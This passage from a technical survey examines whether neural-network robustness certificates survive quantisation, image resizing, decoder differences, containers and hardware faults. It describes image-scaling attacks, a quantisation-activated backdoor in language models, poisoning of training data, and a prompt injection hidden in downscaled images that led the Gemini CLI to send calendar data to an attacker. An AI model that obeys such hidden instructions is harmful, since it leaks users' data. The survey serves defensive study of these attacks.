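Debbas and colleagues compute such bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Unlike separate intervals, it can represent how two neurons vary together. Rounding moves a value by at most one half, so Debbas and colleagues enclose the rounded value between two parallel lines, $x-\frac12$ and $x+\frac12$. They use less steep lines when the range includes saturation. They compute zonotopes through all the layers of both networks and subtract the results.

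The tests used ten networks for aircraft collision avoidance, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The basic method took 2 milliseconds on average. A tighter version, with extra constraints, took 0.38 seconds, against 0.56 seconds for an earlier method. At an L-infinity radius of 3/256, the error intervals had an average width of 1.4 with the tighter version and 8.5 with the earlier method. At 26/256, the tighter version's intervals were wider, at 706 against 435.

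The large widths probably come more from the analysis than from quantisation. Going from 6 to 10 bits makes the rounding steps sixteen times smaller, yet at a radius of 19/256 the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3%. The bounds therefore can't help anyone choose the number of bits.

For some special architectures, the check is much simpler. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, studied networks that apply one layer repeatedly until the result stops changing. Such networks are attractive for controlling machines because a positive number $\mu$, computed from the weights, guarantees that there is exactly one final result and that the repetition reaches it. The guarantee survives quantisation if

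$$\|\Delta W\|<\mu,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weight matrix and $\|\Delta W\|$ is the most it can stretch a vector. For an MNIST network with $\mu=0.227$, 8-bit weights gave $\|\Delta W\|=0.035$, well below the limit. With three or four bits, the repetition diverged and never reached a final result. With five or more it converged, and including the rounding in training restored the guarantee at four bits. This guarantee doesn't say that the class stays the same. At 8 bits, it allows the final result to move by up to 18%, although the measured change was much smaller.

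Training can also prepare an ordinary network for quantisation. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, point out that networks trained for certified robustness lose certified accuracy when engineers compress them. Rounding to a step of $s$ moves each weight by at most $s/2$, so their method looks for the most harmful weight changes within that limit and trains the network to withstand them. They report better standard and certified accuracy than earlier methods under most conditions they tested. But the search is approximate, so the final quantised network still needs its own certificate.

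Quantisation can affect the verifier as well. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, a system that lets a company prove that its network passes a robustness check without revealing the weights. The cryptographic proof uses quantised numbers. PANDA's bounds differed by single-digit percentages from those of CROWN, the verifier it reproduces, and it certified everything CROWN did. The paper acknowledges that passing the quantised check has not been shown to imply that the quantised network is robust.

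### What accuracy tests miss

The effects of quantisation are easiest to overlook when accuracy stays the same. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and calculated the largest difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, while the average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points.

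*When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that tell people what they would have to change to get a different decision. Developers usually calculate this advice with the original model. On ADULT, a standard set of census data, 12.1% of the advised changes led to a different decision from the quantised model than from the original, even though the quantisation method aims to preserve accuracy. The smallest change that worked was also about 16% larger on average. When the researchers included the advice in training, these figures fell to 6.1% and about 7%, with the same accuracy and number of bits.

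Such advice is especially fragile because following it moves a person only just across the decision boundary, while ordinary inputs are usually further from it. In the ProCerDCL experiments by Li and colleagues, simulated 8-bit quantisation changed the prediction for only 2 of 400 unaltered inputs.

*QuantiBias* (2026) describes the same dependence on margins in language models. If rounding acts like random noise, each additional bit halves the noise, so a behaviour with half the margin needs one more bit to be equally stable. A model may therefore need more bits to keep giving unbiased answers to open-ended questions than to keep refusing harmful requests. This is an estimate for average rounding errors, not a certificate.

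An attacker can also prepare a language model that appears harmless at full precision but misbehaves after a user quantises it with common software, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. Their examples of misbehaviour included writing insecure code and inserting chosen content into answers. In 2025, some of the same researchers extended the attack to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Users therefore need to test the safety of the quantised version they run, not just the published model.

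### Computing only the digits that matter

In *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) propose an alternative to fixed quantisation for embedded devices. They found that quantisation errors in image classifiers were rare and hard to predict but serious when they occurred. Their program calculates the most significant digits of each number first and adds more only when a decision depends on them.

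In the linear classifier from earlier, for example, the first decimal digits give $0.2+0.2-0.4=0$, which doesn't settle the sign. With the second digits, the sum is 0.01. The part still missing from each number is less than 0.01, so the sum would stay above 0 even if only the negative number had more digits. The program can therefore stop with the same sign as exact arithmetic, without calculating the whole sum.

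Most comparisons inside a network need very little precision. Kushner and colleagues counted how many blocks, each an 8-bit floating-point number, the program needed for each comparison in one network. In the convolutional layers, 99.6% of 5.29 million comparisons needed only one block, and none needed more than two. In the pooling layers, which pick the largest of several values, 18.3% needed more than one block, and the worst case needed 1,151. The extreme cases were mostly exact ties, where extra digits never show a difference.

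This approach could let a proof in real arithmetic apply directly to the device, because the device would make the same comparisons as the theoretical model. So far it exists only as software and adds considerable overhead. Kushner and colleagues are developing a chip that produces the leading digits first. They also plan to calculate those digits three times, because radiation or a deliberate attack can flip a bit in the hardware and invalidate a guarantee even when the arithmetic is exact.

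## Image decoding and resizing before the model

A certificate covers changes to the model's input $x$, but an attacker sends a file, which the preprocessing $P$ usually decodes and shrinks to a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker can exploit the shrinking step to make a file that looks like one picture to a person but becomes a different picture at the model's input. Even without an attacker, two ordinary versions of $P$ can turn the same file into different inputs.

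### A wolf in a picture of sheep

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) described the first image-scaling attack. The attack altered a photograph of sheep, 224 by 672 pixels, so that it became a picture of a wolf when a program shrank it to 224 by 224, the size to which it shrinks every image. The network correctly classified the smaller picture as a white wolf.

The attack is easiest to follow with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one pixel from each block of the source image and ignores the others. When it shrinks a 4-by-4 image to 2 by 2, it uses only 4 of the 16 pixels. The attacker puts the wolf in the pixels that the program copies and leaves the sheep in the rest. If the program shrinks each side by a factor of ten, the wolf takes up only one pixel in a hundred, and a person sees little more than faint noise.

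The attacker needs to know only the network's input size and the resizing method. Popular libraries offer only a few methods, so a few guesses are usually enough.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, found the root cause. Most resizing methods calculate each output pixel as a weighted average of the source pixels in a small window. Let $\beta$ be the factor by which each side shrinks and $\sigma$ the width of the window in pixels. The centres of neighbouring windows are $\beta$ pixels apart, so if $\sigma$ is smaller than $\beta$, the pixels in the gaps have no effect on the result. The share of source pixels that matter is at most

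$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2 .$$

With a window of two pixels and a factor of eight, this is one pixel in 16. The researchers read the source code of three libraries and found these window widths:

| Library | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Area | Default method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV 4.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | $\beta$ | Bilinear |
| TensorFlow 1.14 | 1 | 2 | 4 | $\beta$ | Bilinear |
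| Pillow 6.0 | 1 | $2\beta$ | $4\beta$ | $\beta$ | Nearest-neighbour, or bilinear when used through PyTorch |

The defaults of OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow were therefore vulnerable. PyTorch's default was much safer because it used Pillow's bilinear resizing, which widens its window as the image shrinks more. These were versions from around 2019, and later ones may behave differently. Xiao and colleagues had suggested bicubic resizing as a safer choice, but in OpenCV and TensorFlow it also skips pixels when the image shrinks by more than a factor of four.

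Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people to say what they saw in attack images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the scaling factor exceeded five. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always noticed the hidden pictures.

### What resizing does to a certified radius

Suppose a certificate holds for an L2 radius $R$ at the model's input. To find out how much the full-size image can change, consider one output value of the resizer. It is a weighted average of source values, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. If the source values change by $\delta_i$ and none of the weights is negative, then

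$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big)^2\le\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i^2 .$$

Now add this up over all output values. Each $\delta_i^2$ is then multiplied by the total weight that this source value has across the whole output. If $W$ is the largest such total, the change $\Delta x$ at the model's input and the change $\Delta s$ at the source satisfy

$$\|\Delta x\|_2\le\sqrt W\,\|\Delta s\|_2 ,$$

so the certificate covers every change to the source with an L2 norm below $R/\sqrt W$.

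Nearest-neighbour resizing gives each copied pixel a weight of 1, so $W=1$ and the radius at the source is $R$. Averaging blocks of $k$ by $k$ pixels gives every pixel a weight of $1/k^2$, so the radius is $kR$. The operator norm, which is the most an operation can stretch a vector, is 1 for copying and $1/k$ for averaging. Neither bound can be improved, because an attacker can reach the first by changing only the copied pixels and the second by changing all the pixels in a block equally.

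The table applies this to an image of 896 by 896 pixels that a program shrinks by a factor of four, with a certified radius of 0.14 at the model's input. The last column shows how closely an attack image can resemble the original, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. It assumes that the hidden picture differs from the shrunken original by 30% of the brightness range (root mean square). Quiring and colleagues consider two images a strong match above 25 decibels and an attack a failure below 15.

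| Method | Source pixels used | L2 radius at the source | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one pixel per block | 1 of 16 | 0.14 | 22.5 dB |
| Average 2 by 2 pixels per block | 4 of 16 | 0.28 | 16.5 dB |
| Average the whole block | 16 of 16 | 0.56 | 10.5 dB |

Wider averaging therefore enlarges the certified radius and makes a hidden picture easier to see. The middle row describes bilinear resizing with a two-pixel window at a factor of four, if the library aligns the centres of the pixels. At odd factors such as three or five, the centre of the window falls exactly on one pixel, and the method copies that pixel. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) note in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that this happens in OpenCV and TensorFlow. The radius at the source can therefore depend on the size of the image, which the attacker chooses.

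The robustness theorem still holds. In the example, the visible picture and the hidden one are about 116 apart in L2 distance at the model's input, hundreds of times the certified radius. A certifier would examine the wolf and might correctly certify it as a wolf. But a change outside the certified radius need not be visible, because a person looks at the full-size image and the certificate applies only to the small one.

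In the L-infinity norm, a weighted average can't change by more than the largest change in its window, so resizing by copying or averaging pixels leaves the certified radius unchanged. Bicubic resizing can amplify changes because some of its weights are negative. Halfway between two pixels, a common version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If each pixel changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by $1.25\varepsilon$. Resizing in both directions can raise this to about $1.56\varepsilon$, and the certified radius at the source shrinks by the same factor.

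### Rounding after the resize

The larger radius $kR$ also depends on the program keeping fractions after averaging. Many programs instead round each average to a whole brightness step. If the 16 pixels in a block add up to 1,607, their average is about 100.44, which rounds to 100. Raising one pixel by one step makes the average 100.5, which rounds to 101.

Rounding changes the output by a full step although the average moved by only a sixteenth of a step. If every block is this close to a rounding threshold, an attacker can change one pixel per block and the L2 distance is the same before and after resizing, so the factor of four is lost. For 8-bit images, block averaging with ordinary rounding still guarantees the radius $R$ at the source. Getting the full $4R$ requires passing the unrounded averages to the network, which is a small change because the next stage usually converts the values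 to floating point.

The next step, normalisation, typically subtracts a fixed number from each colour channel and divides the result by another. A radius measured after normalisation must be multiplied by the smallest of these divisors before it can be compared with brightness values in the image.

### Averaging, filtering and detection

The original attack doesn't work on area scaling, the libraries' name for plain block averaging, so Quiring and colleagues designed two new attacks for it. Both made the network output the chosen class every time, but the hidden picture was visible in every image. Similarity averaged 8.6 decibels for one attack and 6.7 for the other, close to the 10.5 in the table above. Letting the attacker pick the best source image raised these figures only to 16 and 12.

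Averaging can leave traces of the hidden picture that affect the network's classification. Quiring and colleagues also developed a filter that repairs the image before resizing. It replaces each pixel that the resizer will use with the median of its neighbours, leaving out other pixels that the resizer will use. With this filter, the network assigned the original picture's class to at least 99.6% of attack images, and its classifications stayed the same for about 99% of unaltered images. To get past the filter, an attacker had to change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, which left obvious traces.

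The median filter preserves a certificate's radius in the L-infinity norm, because a median can't move by more than the largest change among its pixels. In L2, however, each pixel can belong to four neighbourhoods and so affect four medians. With nearest-neighbour resizing, this argument gives a guaranteed radius of only $R/2$ at the source, whereas block averaging guarantees $kR$. Averaging is therefore the better choice for certification, provided the network's accuracy doesn't suffer.

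Many libraries also offer antialiasing, which widens the window to smooth out fine patterns that would distort the smaller picture. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, tested TensorFlow's version on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs. He resized one photograph of each pair to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels and hid the other inside it at 299 by 299, the input size of the InceptionV3 network.

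| Images | Antialiasing | Network gives the large picture's class | Network gives the hidden picture's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Off | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Attacked | Off | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Unaltered | On | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| Attacked | On | 82.1% | 0.3% |

(For unaltered images, the last column is the rate of chance agreement with the other photograph.)

Antialiasing lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two percentage points and can be orders of magnitude slower on large ones. Lohn's attack was not designed to defeat antialiasing, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the attacks that Quiring and colleagues built specifically for area scaling. Lohn says Pillow resists the attack because it resizes images in several steps. That explanation doesn't match the wide windows that Quiring and colleagues found in Pillow's source code.

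Preventing an attack doesn't reveal that somebody tried one, which matters when a company collects training images from the internet. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) hides a black square in training images to teach the network a backdoor. Altering 5% of the training images made the backdoor work almost every time. The detection methods of the time missed the square because it is small and barely changes the image as a whole.

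A better detector checks the image's frequency spectrum, where the copied pixels produce peaks at predictable places because they lie at regular intervals. In 2023 tests, Quiring and colleagues used this to detect every attack that replaced a whole picture, with no false alarms. For small local changes, their best method found about four in five attacks, with about 1% false alarms (89.8% accuracy on a set that was half attack images). An attacker who knows about the frequency test can evade it, but methods that compare neighbouring pixels held up better, so the researchers recommend combining the two.

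A certificate can still be true for a network trained on images that plant a backdoor. If the backdoor's trigger is small enough to fit inside the ball being checked, a sound verifier won't issue the certificate, and if the trigger is larger, the certificate doesn't cover it.

### Production systems in 2025

Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers behind the root-cause analysis, said in a TU Braunschweig press release (2020) that nobody had yet reported a real attack. The security company Trail of Bits later demonstrated the technique on widely used products. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that reveal written instructions to a language model when a system shrinks them. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that the model was only supposed to read.

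Many newer models no longer need a fixed image size, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads. Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on:

- the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio
- Gemini's web interface, and its programming interface through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent service

In the most serious demonstration, on the Gemini CLI, a user uploaded a harmless-looking image and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack also required the assistant to be able to use outside tools without asking, which the default configuration for connecting to the automation service Zapier allowed. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original large image, so the user could not see what the model received.

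Trail of Bits advises developers to avoid downscaling images and to limit the dimensions of uploads instead. If a system has to transform an image, it should show the user the version that the model will receive, even in command-line tools. Most importantly, the system should never take a sensitive action in response to text in an image unless the user explicitly confirms it. Requiring confirmation would have stopped the theft of the calendar data even if the hidden text had reached the model.

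The company doesn't think that looking for the least vulnerable resizing method is a robust approach, whereas Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling. I think the two positions are compatible. Quiring and colleagues tested replacing one photograph with another, which requires large changes across the whole image. Hiding a few legible words may require much smaller changes, and their experiments don't show how well area scaling would hide or reveal them. Averaging is still the better choice for an image classifier with a certificate, because the larger radius at the source follows from a proof and doesn't depend on what the attacker wants to hide.

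Attacks can also target steps other than resizing. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the summary of a conference talk on the same work, covers audio processing and other preprocessing steps. *Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) describes an attack even earlier in the process, which alters a camera's sensor data so that the camera's own software produces the attack image.

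### When two libraries decode the same file differently

Engineers often train a network with one set of libraries and deploy it with another, for example because the chip in a product has its own image decoder. The resulting differences in the network's input are small and can arise in several ways.

A JPEG file stores a picture as a set of frequencies. A decoder recovers the pixels with an inverse cosine transform, which some libraries approximate for speed. Resizers with the same name can also differ, as the window widths above show. Some hardware decoders output a video format that stores brightness separately from colour, and converting this to red, green and blue gives slightly different values from decoding directly to those colours.

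In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how decoding and resizing affect accuracy, using ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that they processed with several decoders and resizers. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on images prepared with Pillow's decoder and bilinear resizer. It classified 76.6% of the test images correctly with the same preprocessing, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear resizer and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour resizer. Switching only the decoder to FFmpeg lowered accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while switching it to OpenCV had almost no effect.

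The effect of decoders is less consistent than these figures suggest. In the same study's tests of ready-made networks, Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg gave accuracies within 0.04 points of each other, while NVIDIA's DALI decoder typically gave accuracy about a point higher. Wang and colleagues state that these networks were trained on images decoded with Pillow. However, *SysNoise* (2023), a larger benchmark from some of the same researchers, reports the same accuracies for four of them and lists DALI as the training decoder. The one-point drop with the other decoders therefore probably comes from switching away from the decoder used in training.

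*SysNoise* covers more than 20 networks. The table shows how many percentage points of ImageNet accuracy some of them lost when the researchers changed one step after training. For resizing, the worst result is in brackets.

| Network | Original accuracy | Decoder | Resizer | Colour conversion | All changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet, for microcontrollers | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 | 9.97 |
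| MobileNetV2, half width | 64.94% | 1.98 | 2.04 (3.14) | 0.18 | 5.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 | 3.95 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.32% | 0.18 | 0.42 (1.76) | 1.21 | 4.93 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43% | 0.29 | 0.45 (0.93) | 0.17 | 2.32 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63% | 0.61 | 0.43 (0.74) | 0.93 | 2.89 |

The combined column also includes changes inside the network, such as a different number format. Small networks generally lose more than large ones. Transformers such as Swin-Tiny and ViT-Base are more sensitive to colour conversion than the other networks, but the benchmark doesn't establish why. The size of the effect also depends on the task. For a network that finds objects in photographs, changing the decoder made almost no difference, but changing the resizer lowered the standard score by up to 3.15 points.

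Accuracy losses understate how many answers change, and every change matters for a certificate. If a new decoder makes right answers wrong on 3% of all images and corrects wrong answers on another 2%, accuracy falls by only one point, although 5% of the answers have changed.

Training with a random choice of resizer for each image makes accuracy vary less between resizers. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained this way had an accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six resizers they tried, compared with 72.1% to 76.6% for the network trained on one. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, is less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that it made networks less sensitive to the choice of resizer, though the strongest version lowered accuracy by about 20 points. But in *SysNoise*, adversarially trained networks became more sensitive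 to changes in both the decoder and the resizer.

### One brightness step in every value

Decoder differences can look negligible. Wang and colleagues describe the largest one as a single brightness step. (This can't be true of all the resizers, since copying and averaging can give very different results at a sharp edge.) But such steps add up in the L2 norm, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ values. If each changes by one step, the L2 distance on a scale from 0 to 1 is

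$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255}\approx1.52 .$$

If a decoder changes every value in a 224×224 RGB image by one step of 1/255, the L2 distance from the original is about 1.52. This is almost eleven times 36/255, or about 0.14, the radius at which Hu et al. and Zargarbashi et al. report certified accuracy on ImageNet. One-step changes stay within that radius only if they affect at most $36^2=1{,}296$ values, fewer than one in a hundred. If one value in ten changes by one step, the distance is about 0.48.

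Randomised smoothing can reach larger radii but needs a lot of noise. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest possible radius is about 0.95. With $\sigma=0.5$, a radius of 1.52 requires a lower bound of at least 0.9988 on the top class's probability. An L-infinity certificate covers this kind of difference much more easily, because a radius of 2/255 allows every value to change by two steps at once.

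The network's answer may stay the same even when a new decoder changes the image by more than the certified radius. The accuracy figures show that most answers do stay the same. This is expected, since nobody chose the differences to mislead the network. But the certificate doesn't cover changes this large, so an engineer can't use it to conclude that an answer will stay the same.

An engineer may certify the input $x_A$ from one decoder to a radius $R$, while the product's decoder produces a different input $x_B$ from the same file. If the distance $d$ between the two inputs is smaller than $R$, the certificate still holds for $x_B$ with a radius of $R-d$. If $d$ is larger, the certificate guarantees nothing about $x_B$. The simplest solution is to certify $x_B$, using the product's exact preprocessing. A fast Lipschitz certifier can do this for every file as it arrives. The mismatch then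 no longer affects individual certificates, but it still affects published benchmarks, because certified accuracy measured with one decoder doesn't describe a product that uses another.

### From the received file to the decision

All the certifiers described so far start from the model's input. The resizing bound lets a certificate start earlier, from the decoded full-size picture.

Randomised smoothing can cover the same steps without a separate bound. The certifier adds the noise to the full-size picture and treats resizing, rounding and normalisation as the beginning of the base classifier, so the resulting radius applies directly to the full-size picture. Averaging $k$ by $k$ pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by $k$, so the certifier can add noise of $k\sigma$ at full size and the network still receives noise of about $\sigma$. The radius becomes

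$$k\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

which is again $k$ times the usual one. Rounding after the resize no longer needs special treatment, although it can slightly change $p$. The disadvantage is cost. For an image of 896 by 896 pixels, every noisy copy needs 16 times as many random numbers, and the program has to resize each copy separately.

Extending a proof back one more step, to the bytes of the file, is much harder. Changing one byte of a JPEG file can garble much of the picture, and two files with very different bytes can decode to almost the same picture. The distance between two files is therefore a poor measure of the distance between their pictures. A practical certificate would start at the decoded picture and include the exact decoder and version in its trusted base. It would assume that the decoder always produces the same picture from the same file, and that a malicious file can't exploit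 a memory error in the decoder to take over the program.

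## Libraries, containers and memory around the model

A memory error in an image decoder can let a malicious file take over the program that runs the network. The attacker can then replace the weights, or ignore the network and return any answer. Every certificate therefore depends on the assumption that the system runs the verified weights and code, and that neither changes during execution. Ordinary software updates, security flaws in the surrounding software, and faults in the memory chips that hold the weights can all break this assumption.

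### What a container keeps fixed

Engineers usually deliver a network in a container, an isolated environment where a program runs with its own files. A container image is a read-only snapshot of those files, such as the Python interpreter, PyTorch and the picture decoder. Docker, the best-known tool for this, builds the image from a recipe called a Dockerfile. But a container shares the host machine's kernel, as Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) explain in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory and hardware.

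| Part of the system | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|
| Application code, PyTorch, picture decoder | Container image |
| Weights | Container image, or a download at start-up |
| Machine code for the GPU | Container image, or a compiler at start-up |
| GPU driver and the libraries that belong to it | Host |
| Kernel, processor, GPU and memory | Host |

The same container image can run with different low-level code on two machines. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes this for Apertus, an open language model that Swiss institutions trained on up to 4,096 GPUs of the Alps supercomputer. Whenever a container started, the platform inserted libraries from the host, including the GPU drivers and a network library, which the container needed to use the hardware at full speed.

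A bug in the host's kernel also frequently crashed machines during long jobs, which no container image could have prevented. Developers had reported and patched the bug in 2022, but the newest kernel the operators had validated for Alps still contained it during the training in 2025. They avoided the bug by modifying the GPU driver.

A container image can also preserve a bug. One version of NVIDIA's standard PyTorch image included a faulty runtime compiler, which generates GPU code while a program runs. The fault occasionally crashed a job at start-up, and a crash was almost certain when a job used enough GPUs. The engineers used their own image, built with a newer compiler, until NVIDIA released a fixed version.

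Both bugs crashed jobs without changing a model's answers. But the second matters for certification because it concerns code that isn't in the container image. The compiler produces some of the network's machine code on the host.

### Rebuilding gives different software

Keeping the exact container image from the time of certification at least preserves its files, but many projects don't keep it. Malka and colleagues identified the original storage location of 3,620 container images from 2023, and 2,079 were no longer accessible. Anyone who needs one of the missing images again has to rebuild it from the recipe.

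They tried this with 5,298 recipes that had worked on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still produced a container image. For 1,096 of these, they could compare the installed packages with those in the original:

| What stayed the same throughout the container image | Number, of 1,096 |
|---|---|
| Exact version of every package | 70 |
| Major and minor version of every package | 271 |
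| Major version of every package | 406 |
| The list of packages, whatever their versions | 573 |

In half of the container images, at least 22.6% of packages had a different version. Only four rebuilt images had exactly the same file contents as the originals.

These containers held software of all kinds, and most package changes would not affect a network's scores. But a new version of a resizing library can change the model's input, and a new version of PyTorch can change the order of addition. An engineer can't tell from the list of changed packages whether the input or the order of addition has changed.

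In *ML in a Box*, Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) tried to build 1,803 container images from open-source machine-learning projects, and only 41% of the builds succeeded. This figure is not directly comparable with the 72%, because they took the latest recipe from each project whether or not it had ever worked. Among the images that built, the median size was 1.7 GB for serving a trained model and 17 GB for training one. Murray's certifier has about 2,000 lines of code, so even if every line were correct, most of the software that produces the answer would still be in the trusted base.

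The usual advice is to pin versions by naming an exact version of each package in the recipe. Malka and colleagues tested statistically whether recipes that followed this and similar advice were easier to reproduce. Together, the recommendations explained only 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact version, and 5% of the variation in whether the recipe still worked. Individual pinning rules had weak effects, and some were associated with lower reproducibility. The researchers suspect that other factors interfered, such as updates to the container image a recipe builds on.

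I don't read this as evidence against pinning. A recipe can pin PyTorch without pinning the many packages it depends on, so I'd expect partial pinning to have a small effect. Pinning everything is stricter, but it keeps known security flaws in place until somebody changes the recipe.

### Security flaws in the surrounding software

Since at least 2017, researchers have warned about exploitable bugs in machine-learning frameworks and the libraries those frameworks use. Several later flaws affected software that a certified model could easily depend on.

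In September 2023, Google fixed a flaw in libwebp, the standard library for decoding WebP images, after learning that attackers already had an exploit. A malicious image could make the decoder write outside the memory reserved for it, which can allow an attacker to run code. Pillow, the Python library that many image classifiers use to open files, included its own copy of libwebp, so updating the host's operating system did not fix the copy inside a container.

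The flaw in PyTorch affected the loading of weights. Many PyTorch model files use a Python format that can include instructions for the loader to execute, so opening an untrusted file can run an attacker's code. PyTorch offered a "weights only" option to prevent this, and its developers recommended it for untrusted files. In 2025 they disclosed that a malicious file could run code even with the option switched on. This is a particular problem for certification, because a customer has to load a supplier's network before verifying it. A malicious file could take over the customer's computer and make the verification produce whatever result the supplier wanted. Formats such as safetensors store only arrays of numbers and a description of them, so there is much less room for errors in the loader.

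NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU, partly by inserting files from the host. In 2024, NVIDIA disclosed that a malicious container image could use a flaw in the toolkit to reach the host's file system. NVIDIA published a second serious flaw on 17 July 2025 (GCVE, 2025), this time in the small programs that run while a container starts. According to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services*, it let an attacker run code with elevated permissions and scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Openwall (2025) carried the notice of a related flaw, CVE-2025-23267, which might also let an attacker escape from a container. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* lists versions before 1.17.8 as affected. On a server that several customers share, such an escape could expose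 one customer's model to another.

In August 2025, NVIDIA fixed a group of flaws in Triton, its program for answering requests with trained models. An attacker could combine the flaws to take over the server remotely, without a password.

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | What an attacker could gain | Affected versions | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libwebp, CVE-2023-4863 | Decoding a picture only produces pixels | Writing outside the decoder's memory, possibly running code | Before 1.3.2 | 1.3.2, and Pillow 10.0.1 |
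| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | Loading "weights only" can't run code | Running code on the computer that loads the file | Up to 2.5.1 | 2.6.0 |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 | A container can't reach the host's files | Access to the host's file system | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, with a further repair in 1.17.4 |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Starting a container is safe for the host | Running code with elevated permissions | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
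| Triton, CVE-2025-23319 and two related flaws | A request only supplies an input | Control of the server | Before 25.07 | 25.07 |

Nobody has publicly reported an attack on a certified model through any of these flaws. Such an attack is still possible, because none of the flaws depends on whether the model has a certificate.

Installing a security update changes the software on which a model's certificate depends, but postponing it leaves a known flaw open. A decoder update is easier to handle, because a fast certifier can check each new input $x$ as it arrives. An update to PyTorch or the GPU driver is harder, because it can change how the network itself runs.

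### One changed bit in the weights

Weights can also change when no program writes to them. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge that gradually leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows lose their charge and flip before the next refresh. The operating system's write permissions don't prevent this, because attackers access only their own memory.

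In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off. They could flip eight bits across four of the card's memory banks.

In their scenario, the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, and the attacker causes the victim's weights to be stored in memory that contains a vulnerable bit. The researchers tested five ordinary ImageNet networks with half-precision weights. For each network and each of four bits, they tried 50 placements, each exposing a different weight to the flip, and reported the largest loss of accuracy.

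The damage depends on which bit changes. A half-precision number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the significand. In a weight smaller than 1, the highest exponent bit is 0, and changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by $2^{16}=65{,}536$, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311.

| Bit that flipped | Effect on the weight | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
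|---|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit, first location | Multiplied by 65,536 | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| Highest exponent bit, second location | Multiplied by 65,536 | 71.26% | 0.09% |
| Significand bit worth 1/16 | Up to 6.25% larger | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| Lowest significand bit | Up to 0.1% larger | 71.26% | 71.24% |

These are the worst results from 50 placements, but the attacker needs far fewer. With one of the exponent bits, the average loss was 20% of the original accuracy after two placements and more than 99% after eight.

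An accuracy of 0.08% is slightly below random guessing among 1,000 classes, so an operator who monitors the answers would notice quickly. Such sabotage is less dangerous for a certificate than a change that nobody notices. Earlier studies on ordinary processors used bit flips to insert backdoors, but that requires flipping particular bits, and a card with only a few vulnerable bits gives the attacker little choice. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080, and none of the flips it found on the A6000 could hit the highest exponent bit of a single-precision weight.

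None of the five networks had a robustness certificate, but a simple calculation shows how the flip would affect one. Suppose the weight of 0.02 connects a neuron with an activation of 0.1 to the score of one class. The exponent flip would raise that score by about 131, far more than a typical margin. A flip in the lowest significand bit would change it by at most 0.000002, so almost every certificate would still hold.

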